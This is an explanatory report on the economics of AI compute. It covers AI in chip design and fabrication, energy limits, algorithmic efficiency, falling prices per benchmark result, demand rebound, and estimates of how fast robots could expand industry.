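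Checking the design remains the slowest part of the work. Nvidia still has to run its designs on emulators, and Dally says AI is a long way from creating a GPU without human help. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents to an industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group said their chip had worked without another round of manufacturing, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey's lead researcher warned against blaming any single cause, but the drop suggests that better design tools have not yet made chips more likely to work the first time.

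### AI in manufacturing research

Process research, which looks for better ways to make chips, has fewer published results. One of its largest computing tasks is lithography simulation. Light blurs the finest patterns, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask (the template for the pattern) so that the blurred image comes out right. Nvidia says that 350 of its H100 servers can do this work in place of 40,000 ordinary ones, and that using a generative AI model to draft the corrections further doubles the speed. So most of the gain came from faster hardware rather than AI. TSMC has adopted Nvidia's software.

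Image-recognition systems help engineers find the causes of defects. A faulty machine often leaves a typical pattern of bad dies, such as a ring or a scratch. Nakazawa and Kulkarni (2018) trained a neural network to recognise 22 such patterns, and it classified 98.2% of its test cases correctly. However, they trained it on artificial examples. A correct diagnosis also raises yield only if engineers can fix the fault. Manufacturers rarely publish how much these systems raise yield.

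The most informative experiment on tuning a process comes from Kanarik and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, which makes chip-making machines. Human engineers and algorithms competed to find the right settings for a simulated machine that etches deep, narrow holes. Each player was charged for every test wafer, and the lowest total cost won. The algorithms alone usually did worse than the best engineer because they spent money testing hopeless settings. But when an expert started the search and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by half. The experiment covered only one simulated step, and newer AI systems may contain enough knowledge of etching to handle the early part of the search as well.

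AI can also propose new materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable crystals that researchers could try to make. Materials scientists criticised the list because many entries resembled known compounds and few had an obvious use. A material for chips must also survive hundreds of later process steps without contaminating the machines. Intel put hafnium oxide into transistors as an insulator in 2007, after about a decade of research.

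More tools for process research are on the way. Synopsys has announced agents for several stages of chip development, including mask preparation and process simulation (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). No one has independently measured what they achieve.

### Why thinking faster is not enough

Researchers have to test a new process to find out whether it works. Suppose that after the wafers' three months in the fab, engineers need another month to study the results and plan the next trial. If AI eliminated that month, they could run four trials a year instead of three. AI could help more by making each trial more informative or by replacing some trials with simulations. Engineers can also test single steps on partly finished wafers within days, and run several trials at once if none depends on the result of another. But they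 still need finished wafers to learn how a thousand steps affect one another.

Chip design faces fewer physical delays, but it is computationally hard. Even 100 blocks can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 positions in about 10^298 ways. Such placement problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best solution in a reasonable time. Splitting Infinity concludes that AI will help with chip design but not revolutionise it. That conclusion doesn't follow from NP-hardness alone, because designers only need a better layout than today's, and nobody knows how far today's layouts are from the best possible ones. The modest gains from AlphaChip are stronger evidence for it.

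Another obstacle is that much of the knowledge about chips exists only inside companies or in engineers' heads. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that hardware specialists often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, and therefore expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Nvidia got around part of the problem by training a language model, ChipNeMo, on the internal documents and circuit code for every GPU it has designed. Outsiders can't do this, and even Nvidia can't train a model on skills nobody has written down. Companies could record how their engineers work, but they have good reason to keep those records from AI developers that are starting to design their own chips.

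### How far chips can still improve

In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**minimum energy = k × T × ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. Ordinary circuits erase bits all the time. An adder, for example, replaces two numbers with their sum, and nobody can recover the original pair from the sum alone.

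Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm and about six in total if it approached Landauer's limit. A rough calculation shows where the six might come from. Nvidia says Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, can do 15 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second. It draws about 1,400 watts, so each operation uses about 90 femtojoules, enough to erase about 30 million bits at the limit. An ideal circuit that had to erase 30 bits per operation would need a millionth of that energy.

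Conventional chips can't get close to this because they also have to charge wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 600 for sending a single bit across a chip. It adds up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage, and concludes that the present technology could become roughly 200 times more efficient, close to Forethought's two orders of magnitude.

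The distance to Landauer's limit depends on how many bits a computation needs to erase. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) projected that the historical trend, a doubling of efficiency every 1.57 years, would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years. At that rate, efficiency would improve by anywhere from three to more than eleven orders of magnitude before reaching the limit, so an estimate of six is little more than a guess.

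Some proposals would get around the limit. Gammaitoni (2011), in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty*, argued that a switch could use less energy if its users accepted some uncertainty about which state it was in. AI models already tolerate imprecise numbers, so they may tolerate this uncertainty too. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits by using circuits whose outputs determine their inputs. In theory, it has no minimum energy per operation. Splitting Infinity doubts that it will be worthwhile on Earth because the circuits are more complicated and need more error correction. It is also sceptical of computing with light, since optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors.

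The larger problem is that Landauer's limit concerns energy, while buyers pay mostly for hardware. In the earlier breakdown of yearly costs at an AI data centre, electricity made up 6% and the building, with its power and cooling systems, 19%. A chip that used a hundredth of the energy but was no faster would therefore save at most about a quarter of the total. For the price of an operation to fall a hundredfold, hardware would have to perform about a hundred times as many operations per dollar. Lower energy use helps, because heat limits how many circuits can run at once and how closely designers can stack them. But it doesn't make wafers, memory or packaging cheaper, so we can infer little about how far prices can fall from a physical limit of six orders of magnitude on efficiency gains.

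If chips do stop improving, compute could still get cheaper for a while. Splitting Infinity expects chips to stop improving in perhaps 30 years, and points out that manufacturers around the world would then catch up with the leaders and compete on price. Owners could also keep their chips for decades, because better ones would no longer come along and reduce their value. That loss of value is one of the largest parts of the cost of an hour of computing today.

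## Algorithmic progress: the same result from less computation

AI can also get cheaper on the same chips if developers produce the same result with fewer operations. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a doctoral-level science test at a cost of about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question, according to Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). The price fell about 725-fold in under 18 months. Hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year would explain less than a factor of two, so better algorithms and lower profit margins must account for most of the rest.

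### How algorithms save compute

A language model calculates with its weights. Ordinary models use all of them for every token, at about two operations per weight. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. This gives two rules of thumb:

**compute to train a model ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens**

**compute to run it ≈ 2 × weights in use × tokens read and written**

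Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Their designers split the network's large layers into many smaller blocks, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. If a model has 100 billion weights but uses only 10 billion per token, it does 20 billion operations per token instead of 200 billion.

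The real saving is less than tenfold, because such a model isn't as good as an ordinary "dense" model that uses all 100 billion weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates from the literature that put the saving in training compute at about twofold for models of equal quality. The chips still have to hold all 100 billion weights, so the method doesn't save memory.

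Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The trained teacher processes a lot of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to reproduce these probabilities. They contain more information than the text alone. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the student learns that "sofa" is a plausible next word and "Tuesday" is not, even if the text says "mat". Many developers instead train the student on the teacher's written answers. A student with a tenth of the weights costs about a tenth as much to run per token. But someone must first pay for the teacher, so distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities much more than the cost of new ones.

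Developers can reach the same score with fewer training tokens if they use better data. Filtering out duplicate pages and spam helps because models learn little from them. Li and colleagues (2024) claimed a tenfold saving for their filtered dataset, although most of the older web datasets they tested were within a factor of three of one another.

Developers can also save compute by choosing a better balance between weights and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any added compute to train a larger model. With 100 times the compute, their rule gives about 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, or tenfold each in this case. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a 280-billion-weight model trained with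 the same compute. It also needed a quarter as many operations per token to run.

### How researchers measure the saving

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score and comparing how much compute the old and new algorithms need to reach it. If the old one needs 10^22 operations and the new one needs 10^21, the compute-equivalent gain is ten.

An early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown also pointed out that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so a forecast that leaves out either one will be far off after a few years.

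The usual estimate for language models, about 3× a year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected the scores, sizes and training data of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its size, data and year. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Because budgets grew while algorithms improved, some of the gain attributed to algorithms may have come from larger budgets. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could shrink the total gain over the period by a factor of ten.

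Two later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) placed models from different periods on a single capability scale and estimated about 6× a year, with very wide uncertainty. In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability, might be as fast as 60× a year.

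Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil the leading models and copy methods that others paid to discover. Some followers also tune small models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates the gain. Scher's figure is therefore consistent with much slower progress on new capabilities. The catch-up rate matters more for the price of a fixed result, because some model can already produce that result.

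### Savings that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. To find out which inventions produced it, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, they saved 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the main design before transformers appeared in 2017. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

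Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain exists only at large scale. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The reason lies in how error falls as compute grows. For a well-trained model, a simple formula describes it:

**error above the minimum = a × compute^−α**

If the old design has an exponent of α and the new one has a larger exponent, β, the new design's advantage grows in proportion to compute^(1 − α/β). If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 1.6. If the exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale.

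For the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Less compute at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between weights and training tokens | 3.7× |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6× |

This is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. By the rule of thumb for training, and at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, training it would take about 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger, and over that range a small error in an exponent makes a large difference to the result. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that most individual improvements are small is more reliable, because it comes directly from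 the experiments.

If the finding about scale is right, past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. Only the second comparison helps the developer predict next year's costs, because nobody is choosing between a transformer and an LSTM today. At a small budget of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law.

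This also means that algorithms and chips are not entirely separate sources of cheaper AI. A shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress by keeping developers from reaching the scale at which a new method helps, or from noticing that it does. However, the study stops in 2023 and covers only training, so it leaves out the many ways to run a finished model more cheaply.

### The price of a fixed result

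Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured prices directly. They took token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, for April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider each time. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests, which gave the price of running a whole benchmark. A regression then estimated how fast that price fell each year for models with the same score. The main results include only models that were better or cheaper than everything before them:

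| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Yearly fall, open-weight models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models |

From this they conclude that the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software result is so uncertain that it is consistent with no fall at all.

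Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same ones, so competition should keep margins thin, and falling prices should mostly reflect falling costs. Gundlach and colleagues use this to separate technology from competition. With an open-weight trend of 4.6× and hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, the division works out as follows:

| Cause | If prices fall 5× a year | If prices fall 10× a year |
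|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Algorithms (4.6 ÷ 1.5) | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| Margins and competition (the remainder) | 1.1× | 2.2× |
| Product | 5× | 10× |

On these figures, algorithms contribute more than hardware and thinner margins combined if prices fall fivefold, and about as much if they fall tenfold.

The choice of hardware trend makes little difference to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Rahman reported a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a 1.3-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues treat the figure as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which is a 1.43-fold improvement. Using 1.3 instead would make the algorithmic share about 3.5×.

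The choice of models matters far more. If the regression includes every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim for speed or for skills that these tests don't measure. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the 3× figure applies to the best models for this purpose rather than typical ones.

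"Algorithms" in this division also includes every technical gain not counted in the hardware trend. Software that keeps chips busier, for example, makes each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, and so do some of the improvements from shorter number formats. H100 rents were also falling for much of this period, and if they fell faster than the hardware trend, the difference is also counted under algorithms. The number of operations per result has therefore probably fallen by less than 3× a year.

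### Faster falls for new capabilities

Epoch AI found an even faster fall in the price of a fixed result. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of compute fell only about a sixth as fast in historical data, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch tracked AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years.

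The average obscures how much faster prices fall for new capabilities than for old ones. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the price of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when the score is a new record and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and fivefold a year. The o3 example, at about 80-fold a year, is therefore typical of a new capability but a poor guide to later price falls. *The Price of Progress* found the same pattern in science questions, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

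One explanation is that the first company to offer a capability can charge a high profit margin until others catch up. Another is that the first model to reach a score does so inefficiently, and engineers then improve the algorithms. We can't distinguish the two from prices alone. Developers may also train their models for these benchmarks, though Emberson and Roodman don't think this explains the whole fall in price.

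### Price per token and price per task

Zhu's index of token prices falls only about 40% a year at constant quality, which seems hard to reconcile with a 13-fold fall. Part of the gap arises because the index covers all the models on sale, while the other studies track the cheapest. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of period and scores, and from how many tokens a model needs for an answer.

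Almost all of the fall in Zhu's index happened when new models came out, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing one. Half of the fall happened in February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Rising chip rents may have contributed, but seven months is too short a period to tell.

An August 2026 version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, which could follow a different trend from the price per token. The November revision withdrew that result. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

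There is better evidence that the price per token and the cost per task can diverge at a single point in time. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that analyse data. Dividing the work among several coordinated agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models, even though the price per token was the same. The choice of model mattered more, as a task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model from China.

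The average price per token is also a poor guide to total cost when some tokens cost far more than others. In the coding tasks studied in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), about 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is text that the provider had already processed and could reuse. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost. At the study's prices, one output token cost as much as 50 cached ones. An agent that rereads its notes more often uses more of these cheap cached tokens, which could lower its average price per token while raising its total bill.

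### Why the best models cost more to run

The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, even as old results get cheaper. The best models are larger and write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall, so much of the progress came from spending more per question.

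Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs mostly reflect longer tasks. For tasks long enough that the best models complete them only half the time, running the model costs about 3% of what a human would charge, and that share has not risen as models have improved. AI would then be no more expensive relative to an employee, but a fixed budget still covers fewer of the hardest tasks.

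Some of the extra computation may be hard to remove. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and much of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord on this point and adds that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. Algorithms can shorten each step or reduce the computation it takes, but they can't always eliminate it. The Epoch AI piece also argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o3, though the data are thin.

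### Whether cheaper results raise the demand for chips

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same could happen with compute. Suppose an algorithm reduces the operations needed for each result by a factor of g. At an unchanged price per operation, results become g times cheaper, and users buy g^ε times as many, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Total demand for operations then changes by:

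**g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)**

If the elasticity is above one, demand for chips rises. If it is below one, users still want more results, but they need fewer operations in total. When the supply of chips is fixed, the rent has to adjust until demand matches it. For a threefold saving, the outcomes are:

| Elasticity | Demand for operations at the old rent | Price of an operation | Price of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
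| 0.5 | −42% | −67% | −89% |
| 1 | no change | no change | −67% |
| 2 | three times as high | +73% | −42% |

The result gets cheaper in every row. The rebound can offset part of the saving by raising the price of an operation, but in this model it can't offset all of it.

Spending on AI is consistent with a strong rebound. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficient R1 model led investors to expect lower demand for chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. But buyers spent 56% more on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Developers also seem to use savings in training to build larger models. Hindustan Times cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training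 leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

This doesn't prove that cheaper results caused the growth, because AI models also became much more capable, and customers would have bought more of them even at constant prices. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year while the price of a fixed result fell 13-fold. If the lower price explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.5, but better models surely explain a large part of it.

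A more direct estimate points to a weaker rebound. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and estimated a short-run elasticity just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, a threefold saving would raise the demand for operations by only 12%. This estimate may be too high for the market as a whole, because some users who respond to a price cut are switching from another model. The response could be larger over several years, though, since companies need time to find new uses for cheap AI and build products around them.

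If demand was fairly inelastic in 2026, as SemiAnalysis believes, the rebound would be weaker still. With an elasticity below one, better algorithms alone would have lowered rents that year. The increase in rents would then have to come from models that could do more kinds of work and from the shortage of memory and chips.

If manufacturers can add chips at a constant cost, a rebound in demand eventually leads to more chips instead of higher rents. Competition brings the rent back to that cost, so users get the full threefold saving.

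## Robots from the mine to the chip factory

Manufacturers can add chips only as fast as people build fabs, power stations and the machines inside them. Robots could in principle do this work, along with the mining, refining and assembly behind it. Automating the fab alone would save little money, but automating the whole supply chain could save much more and let the industry grow faster than human builders allow.

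### The work that people still do

Automation has gone furthest in mining. Driverless trucks navigate with satellite positioning, radar and laser sensors, while one controller supervises many of them remotely. The mining company Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks in Australia worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. In May 2025, the Chinese power company Huaneng started using 100 driverless electric trucks at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, and said they were 20% more productive than trucks with drivers. People still repair the trucks, set explosives and operate many of the shovels. Loading and hauling are only part of a mine's costs, so these savings lower the cost of ore by much less than 15%.

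Refineries and chemical plants need few people on each shift, because pumps move the material and automatic controllers keep temperatures and pressures steady. Operators step in when conditions change, and AI has started to do some of this work. In 2022, software from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Yokogawa later reported that a similar system at a Saudi gas plant cut steam use by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%. Cleaning tanks, replacing valves and repairing pipes are still mostly manual jobs.

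Construction is much less automated, partly because a building site changes every day. Robots do best at repetitive jobs on flat floors. In January 2026, the toolmaker DeWalt reported that its robots had drilled more than 90,000 holes in the floors of new data centres, up to ten times as fast as workers with ordinary drills. But drilling is a small part of building a data centre. Electricians still pull cables through crowded ducts and connect them by hand, and pipe fitters do similar work in fabs.

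Chip-making machines also need a lot of skilled labour. According to press reports, 250 engineers needed about six months to install one of ASML's newest type of EUV machine, which is about 125 person-years of work. Once a machine is running, technicians regularly open it to clean it and replace worn parts. In 2024, Lam Research introduced a robot called Dextro for some of these jobs. It installs one type of replacement part more than twice as accurately as a person can, according to Lam, but a technician has to wheel the robot to the machine.

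Humanoid robots have started with simple factory jobs. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the start-up Figure picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, about eight months of full-time work for one employee. The forearm broke down more often than any other component. Nearly all of these results come from companies that sell or own the robots, and they describe single tasks rather than whole jobs.

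### The case for an industrial explosion

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks poor control software is mainly what holds robots back. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that AI able to do any human job could also control machines as well as skilled workers do. Robots and factories could then build more robots and factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

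People who expect such an "industrial explosion" often divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. In the second, robots replace the workers. In the third, very small machines copy themselves much faster than factories can, as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

The first stage needs no new robots, and a rough estimate puts the increase in physical output at about tenfold:

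| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers perform like the best | 2× |
| Average firms run as well as the best | 3× |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | 2× |
| All three together | 12×, rounded down to 10× |

This is probably too high for the economy as a whole. The best firms often employ the best workers and own the best machines, so the first two gains overlap. Better advice also can't give every firm better machines. The figure is certainly too high for an existing fab, whose machines already run day and night. Raising their uptime from 75% to 90% would produce only 20% more wafers. AI-directed workers could help chip making more by building new fabs faster. If AI could guide inexperienced crews in Arizona as well as veterans guide crews in Taiwan, a new American fab might take two years to build instead of more than three.

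Shulman similarly argues that the chip companies ASML and TSMC struggle to expand quickly because they have to find, train and relocate specialists, whom they may later have to dismiss. AI with the same skills, he argues, would remove much of that difficulty. He also thinks both companies expand more slowly than they could because they fear a fall in demand. In 2023, TSMC expected AI chips to grow from 6% of its revenue to somewhere in the teens within five years, but they reached the mid-teens in 2024.

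The profits could pay for very wasteful expansion. Shulman estimates that an H100 has about as much computing power as a human brain. If it could do the work of someone who earns $100 an hour, it would earn back its $30,000 price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Building chips quickly would cost more, because companies would have to recover the cost of their factories sooner. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. If every supplier for the B200 raised its prices by the same factor, the chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to about $15,500, still less than half what Nvidia charges.

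The argument is weakest in assuming that one chip can replace one skilled person. The brain's computing power is uncertain, and today's AI systems don't use a chip as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons. But even if it took 20 chips to do one person's work, the chips would pay for themselves in about eight months.

### How quickly robots could build more robots

The speed of an industrial explosion depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and factories would need to build an equal stock. One way to estimate it is to compare the value factories add each year with the value of their fixed assets. American manufacturing added $2.67 trillion in 2022, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, which reproduces data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau's figures in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* put the sector's fixed assets at $5.46 trillion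 that year. At that rate, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their fixed assets are worth.

New factories can also start producing before those two years are over. If all output immediately became new capacity, capital would grow 49% a year with continuous compounding and double in 1.4 years. But factories take time to build. If output becomes working capacity only after a delay of L years, the growth rate g satisfies:

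**g = 0.49 × e^(−g × L)**

The doubling time is then ln 2 ÷ g. It also depends on how much AI could raise the output of existing factories, for example by running them at night:

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time at today's output | Doubling time if AI doubles output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| One year | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Two years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |

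A doubling time of one year therefore requires both much more productive factories and much faster construction. The bureau's fixed assets include intellectual property such as research and software, so the physical capital is smaller and could double sooner than the calculation suggests. Other errors make the calculated doubling time too short. The calculation leaves out the need to replace worn-out equipment, robots' running costs, and the mines and power stations that factories depend on. It also treats food and medicine as if they could become machines.

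The other way is to compare the value of a robot's work with its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock might do three times as much work, or six times as much if AI controls it as well as the best workers control their hands. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, enough to repay a price of $100,000 in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human planning and management might bring it back to about one year.

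This method is weaker because it values robots' work at today's wages. The first robots could earn that much, but wages for the same work would fall once there were millions of them. A tenfold fall in wages would lengthen the simple payback period from five months to more than four years, unless robots became cheaper too. They probably would, since much of their price pays for human labour, but the calculation doesn't show how much cheaper.

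Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids both problems by counting all the industries involved. He uses input-output tables for 402 American industries, together with data on the equipment each one needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In each industry, output has to cover:

**inputs that other industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × existing equipment**

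Growth is limited to the highest rate at which every industry can still do this. With American production methods from 2017 and no human labour, Binder finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making the robots and their chips ten times as expensive would barely change these doubling times, because they are a small part of the economy. His result is better evidence than either short calculation, but it also depends on how many hours a day machines can run, so the longer series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates separate rates for several levels of use.

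A maximum growth rate says little about the first few years, when there are hardly any robots. The series models this start by assuming that investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output into an automated sector, which then reinvests everything it produces:

**yearly growth of automated capital = g × automated capital + yearly outside investment**

Suppose outside investors contribute $1.5 trillion a year, about 5% of American GDP, to an automated sector that would double every year without that money. The sector would own $6.5 trillion of capital after two years, more than all American manufacturing does now, and $67 trillion after five. Doubling the contribution would bring it to those totals less than a year sooner. But this assumes that the money can buy working automated factories from the first day, and today's machine builders couldn't supply them.

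### How doublings could speed up growth

Robots that become cheaper to make can also multiply faster. Under Wright's law, if costs halve after three doublings of cumulative production, each doubling makes a robot about 21% cheaper. A stock of robots and factories that needs 21% fewer resources to copy itself can do so in 21% less time. If the first doubling took 1 year, the next three would take 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years.

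The number of doublings needed to halve costs varies widely. It was between 1 and 2.5 for hardware in the data of Nagy and colleagues, and between 1 and 10 for chemicals. Bloom, Jones and colleagues' research data imply about three for the American economy as a whole and only 0.2 for transistors, but those figures count doublings of research rather than production. For a thousandfold increase in robots, which takes ten doublings, the consequences are:

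| Doublings needed to halve costs | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

These times are too optimistic because all parts of the system have to improve together. The world has made relatively few humanoid robots, so their cumulative production can double quickly and their price may fall soon. Steel and concrete would take much longer to get cheaper this way because the world has made them for well over a century. Cheaper robots also don't make concrete harden faster. If only part of the historical fall in costs came from production itself, as the wartime data suggest, growth would accelerate less.

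### Hands, repairs and know-how

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems and their robots could keep themselves running and increase their numbers without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

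Lee doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals small injuries. A robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out in a week. Cotra thinks better AI matters more than better bodies, and she believes the same was true for self-driving cars. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

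Binder gives some support to Cotra's view. Factory robots have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, and people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. But surgical robots have expensive instruments and a staff to maintain them, so they are poor evidence that a cheap robot would last. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Figure's robots worked more than 1,000 hours in total at BMW, but over eleven months, on one task, and with repairs. Binder's example shows how large the profits could be if robots become reliable, but it isn't evidence that they soon will.

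Lee's main evidence comes from robots that worked well years before they became common. When he saw Starship's small delivery robots bringing lunch to students at an American university, he expected them to spread quickly. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still rare. He thinks repairs and thin profit margins may have slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations about a decade ago, but the company needed years to deal with most of the rest.

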